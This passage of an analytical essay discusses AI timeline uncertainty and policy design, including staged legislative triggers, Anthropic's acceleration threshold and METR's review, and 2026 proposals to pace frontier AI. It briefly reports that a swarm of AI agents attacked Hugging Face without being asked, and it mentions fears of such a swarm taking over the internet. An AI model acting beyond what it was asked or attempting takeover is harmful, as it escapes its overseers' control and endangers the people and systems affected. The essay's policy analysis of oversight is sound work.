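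People who specialize in scenarios where AI arrives late can also try projects that would make no sense if it were two years away. Ord's example is a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless with only two years to build it but might be the most important project of all with ten. If AI has caused mass unemployment by then, campaigning to slow it down could win elections.

A newcomer's best choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. If 90 of the hundred people already worked on early dates, the next person would add about 2.3 times as much by working on late ones. Nobody seems to have measured how the AI safety community divides its effort. Ord suspects that it may already be focusing too much on early arrival. Another commenter on his essay disagrees, saying that research on problems other than alignment almost never considers who would solve them if AI came soon.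 Coefficient Giving guesses that the present split is fairly close to what its leverage figures imply. Ord is more confident that governments give far too little attention to the chance that AI arrives soon.

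## Acting in stages and revising as evidence arrives

A government can prepare for early arrival without assuming it will happen. It can do the slow, cheap work now, agree on an observable event that will trigger the expensive work, and watch for that event. This should suit people who distrust forecasts, because it commits them to act on what they observe instead of on a predicted year.

Acting in stages doesn't mean waiting until the experts agree. Ord warned in his Forethought essay that the uncertainty about dates probably won't clear up until the events are close, when only the bluntest responses will be possible.

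Suppose a legislator wants to license the most powerful AI systems, but only once AI is doing much of the work of improving AI. Her plan needs five parts:

- an indicator, such as the pace at which the leading companies' models improve
- a threshold, such as twice the average pace of 2024 and 2025
- someone to measure it who can see the companies' data and has nothing to gain from the answer
- a response that is ready to use, such as a licensing law that has passed but isn't yet in force
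- a lead time shorter than the warning the indicator gives.

She can check the last part with simple arithmetic:

time to measure + time to decide + time for the response to take effect < warning time

### A three-year law and one year's notice

Suppose a licensing law takes three years from first draft to enforcement, and the indicator reaches its threshold one year before the milestone. If the legislator waits until then to start drafting, her law will take effect two years after the milestone, whatever year that is, even though the indicator worked perfectly.

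She has to start at least two years before the indicator reaches the threshold, and only a forecast can help her judge when that is. The table uses the invented forecast from the first section, with any early work beginning at the end of 2026. In the last row, she spends two and a half years on drafting, hearings and hiring, leaving six months of work for after the trigger.

| Plan | When the law takes effect | Chance that it is in time |
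|---|---|---|
| Start at the trigger | Two years after the milestone | 0% |
| Bring in the whole law now | End of 2029 | 67% |
| Prepare now, finish after the trigger | Six months before the milestone, or the end of 2029 if that is later | 67% |

The last two plans are equally likely to be in time. But with a 2045 milestone, companies would have spent about 15 years under the rules if she brought in the whole law now, and only six months if she waited for the trigger before finishing it.

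Staging therefore removes most of the disadvantage of acting early, but the legislator still needs a forecast to decide how soon to begin preparing. On the invented forecast, starting a year later lowers her chance of being in time from 67% to 58%. On the LEAP experts' spring answers, the same delay lowers it by less than two percentage points.

Legislatures can easily take three years to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

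Officials can move much faster when they already have the powers they need. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. The officials responded to what the models could do, so they didn't need to know when transformative AI would arrive.

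### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has set itself a trigger of this kind and may already have reached it. The threshold is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic will count it as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For a dramatic acceleration, three things must be true:

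- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.
- The automation of research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9x a year, it would have to grow 81x a year, not 18x.

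In early November, Cotra reported that Anthropic had told prospective investors in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's assessment of the company's research, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". If they had, the statement to investors came more than three months late.

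The dispute is hard to settle, partly because METR and Anthropic use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses its fastest sustained period. If that period was 20% faster than the average, a doubling by METR's measure is only a 1.67x increase by Anthropic's. METR's range is also wide, from 1.3x to 3x, so its evidence implies roughly even odds that the pace had doubled.

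The words "plausibly" and "substantial" leave more room for argument. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, but someone who agreed with him could still call AI's share substantial. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding.

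Setting a precise threshold for such uncertain measurements also encourages quibbling over small differences. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from Anthropic's private August report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97x on one leading indicator. METR thought the public version would have been more informative if it had said roughly two instead of below two. Nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to distinguish 1.97x from 2.03x, so a company that wants more time can easily claim to be just below the threshold.

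The legislator could avoid this by acting on the probability that companies have crossed the line. Under the cost-to-loss rule, a 50% chance justifies any precaution that costs less than half the loss it would prevent.

### What happens when Anthropic reaches it

Anthropic isn't obliged to stop developing AI when it reaches the threshold. It plans ambitious security research, and says it will keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. It also promises to test its models' behaviour systematically and to publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It recommends that the whole industry go further, for example by protecting models from theft by the most capable states, but won't commit to doing so on its own.

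Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally advanced model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If every competitor that will soon have one can already make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes AI as starting to improve itself across the industry, so Anthropic probably can't show that it is far enough ahead for the first commitment to apply. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

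Anthropic's earlier rules were stricter. According to Semafor, they required the company to stop training once AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026, and one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that sets such a requirement for itself alone has a strong reason to remove it as its rivals get closer.

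Anthropic revised the acceleration threshold in April and again in July. Since July, the threshold has excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI kept it steady, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It reasons that progress in that case might continue at the same pace. The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

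In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would rather they honoured it. He is right, because a threshold that a company can move at the last moment gives the public little more assurance than a promise to use good judgement.

Outside measurement helps only if the outsiders have access before the company reaches its own verdict. Anthropic guarantees a full external review when it has heavily redacted a risk report on models it has judged to be over the threshold. The trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for one. Otherwise, the company whose measurements are in doubt decides whether anyone else must check them. Anthropic invited METR in before declaring that it had crossed the threshold, and without that invitation the public would have had only the company's own statements.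 But METR had to accept Anthropic's right to redact non-public information.

A law could specify in advance who measures, the baseline and the data, and guarantee access to the data. It would also need a way to replace tests that become too easy for newer models, since Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

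How much warning the threshold gives depends on another forecast. The AI Futures Project's November methods put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. If Anthropic crossed the threshold in October 2026, that would leave between four and 20 months. METR's eleven weeks of work would take up more than half of the shorter period, and the three-year law would come too late in either case.

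### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing this work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow, though no company could risk slowing down alone.

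The employees didn't name a year or ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many could sign, since they had to agree only that the option might be needed. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Another OpenAI employee, Jason Wolfe, considered the work urgent because many experts found an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. The two supported the same preparation with very different degrees of confidence about the date.

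Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was small or overwhelming. He objected that the signatories were preparing to decide later when they already had enough reason to act.

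Amodei went further than the letter in September and called for AI companies to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He was using a short-range forecast about a specific danger, based on something that had just happened.

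Amodei also argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. If he is right, a slowdown can come too early as well as too late, which is a good reason to tie its timing to what models can do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the most advanced development. Amodei suggests that a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

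The waiting period slows a company more as progress gets faster, so legislators could agree on the rule without agreeing on how soon progress will speed up. Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every 12 months. Waiting three months each time would reduce its pace by at most 20%. If it builds one every four months, the same wait could reduce its pace by up to 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

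David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that Anthropic was seeking rules that would serve its own interests. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

There are reasons to take the charge seriously. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, who run competing companies, had welcomed the essay. Their support could reflect real concern or the leading companies' shared interest in keeping newcomers out. But a company can benefit from a rule that is also needed, so the charge is weak evidence about how close the danger is. It is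 a better argument for Karpf's view that the industry shouldn't police itself, and for having someone independent set the thresholds.

The proposals depend on short timelines to very different degrees.

| Measure | Does the case for it need a short timeline? |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments, testing and audits | No, because today's models have already caused serious incidents |
| Evaluators inside companies | No, because any trigger needs someone to measure it |
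| Tools for an international slowdown | Only a modest chance of early arrival, though a short timeline makes the work more urgent |
| Waiting period before a stronger model helps build the next | No, if the rule applies only once AI is speeding up AI research |
| Industry-wide pause now | Mostly, since a pause does the most harm if the danger is far off |

Lifland and colleagues make the argument that depends most on the date. They write that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or substantially slow development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies aren't on track to make such a system safe. Someone who expects one in 2040 could agree with them about the danger and still think a pause next year would waste time better spent studying more capable models.

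### How forecasts change what they forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon can help make itself true. Investors who believe it may give companies more money for chips, which speeds up development. A company that expects a rival to get there first may cut its safety work to move faster.

Some evidence supports parts of this story. Anthropic said in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. These examples show companies responding to competition and using optimistic expectations to attract money, but not that published timeline forecasts made them move faster, since they would have wanted customers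 and profits anyway. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the forecasts separately.

Short timelines can also lead people to slow AI down. The July signatories asked for help because they thought automated research might be close, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their statement. After this public response, Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he changed his probabilities largely because of that day's news.

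So far, though, this is evidence only that people support a slowdown. METR found that Anthropic's research was still running at about twice its earlier pace in October, a month after Amodei called for the industry to slow. He also promised that progress would "still seem fast". Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had at least partly halted some work by late July, but it did so after the attack on Hugging Face and seems to have been responding to that incident rather than to a forecast.

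The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast, by Lifland and colleagues, assumes no slowdown, so a successful slowdown will make its dates look wrong. If governments impose a long pause next spring and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the result will neither refute the forecast nor confirm it, because its assumption of no slowdown won't have held.

If companies adopt 90-day waits and the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, forecasters could blame the waits, while their critics could say that AI was never that close. Both sides should agree now on how large a slowdown would mean the prediction no longer counts. They could also keep checking the forecast's inputs, such as computing power and the pace of research, until the slowdown begins.

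Even without a slowdown, forecasters can lose credibility when the year they named passes without the predicted event. Ord expects some of this in 2027 because of how news outlets reported *AI 2027*. In his Forethought essay, he points out that most people treat a named year as when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If transformative AI takes until 2035, he thinks people working on its risks may have lost much of their influence by then.

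The risk of looking wrong is large even for a forecaster whose probabilities are right. Kokotajlo's March distribution peaked in 2028 but left a 73% chance that the year would end without the milestone. A forecaster with that distribution who publicised only the most likely year would have about a three in four chance of looking wrong. Ord's worry is a prediction, however, and nobody seems to have a good measure of how much trust forecasters lose when a date passes. The AI Futures Project will provide an unusually public test if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher or a slowdown.

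A legislator can protect herself by leaving the year out of her public case. She can say that licensing will begin if an independent evaluator finds that AI has doubled the pace of AI research, and that it will lapse if the pace stays below an agreed level for two years. If nothing happens in 2027, she hasn't broken a promise or lost an argument. She still has to explain why preparation should start now, and she can do that by citing the 33% probability, in the invented forecast, that AI arrives before the law could be ready.
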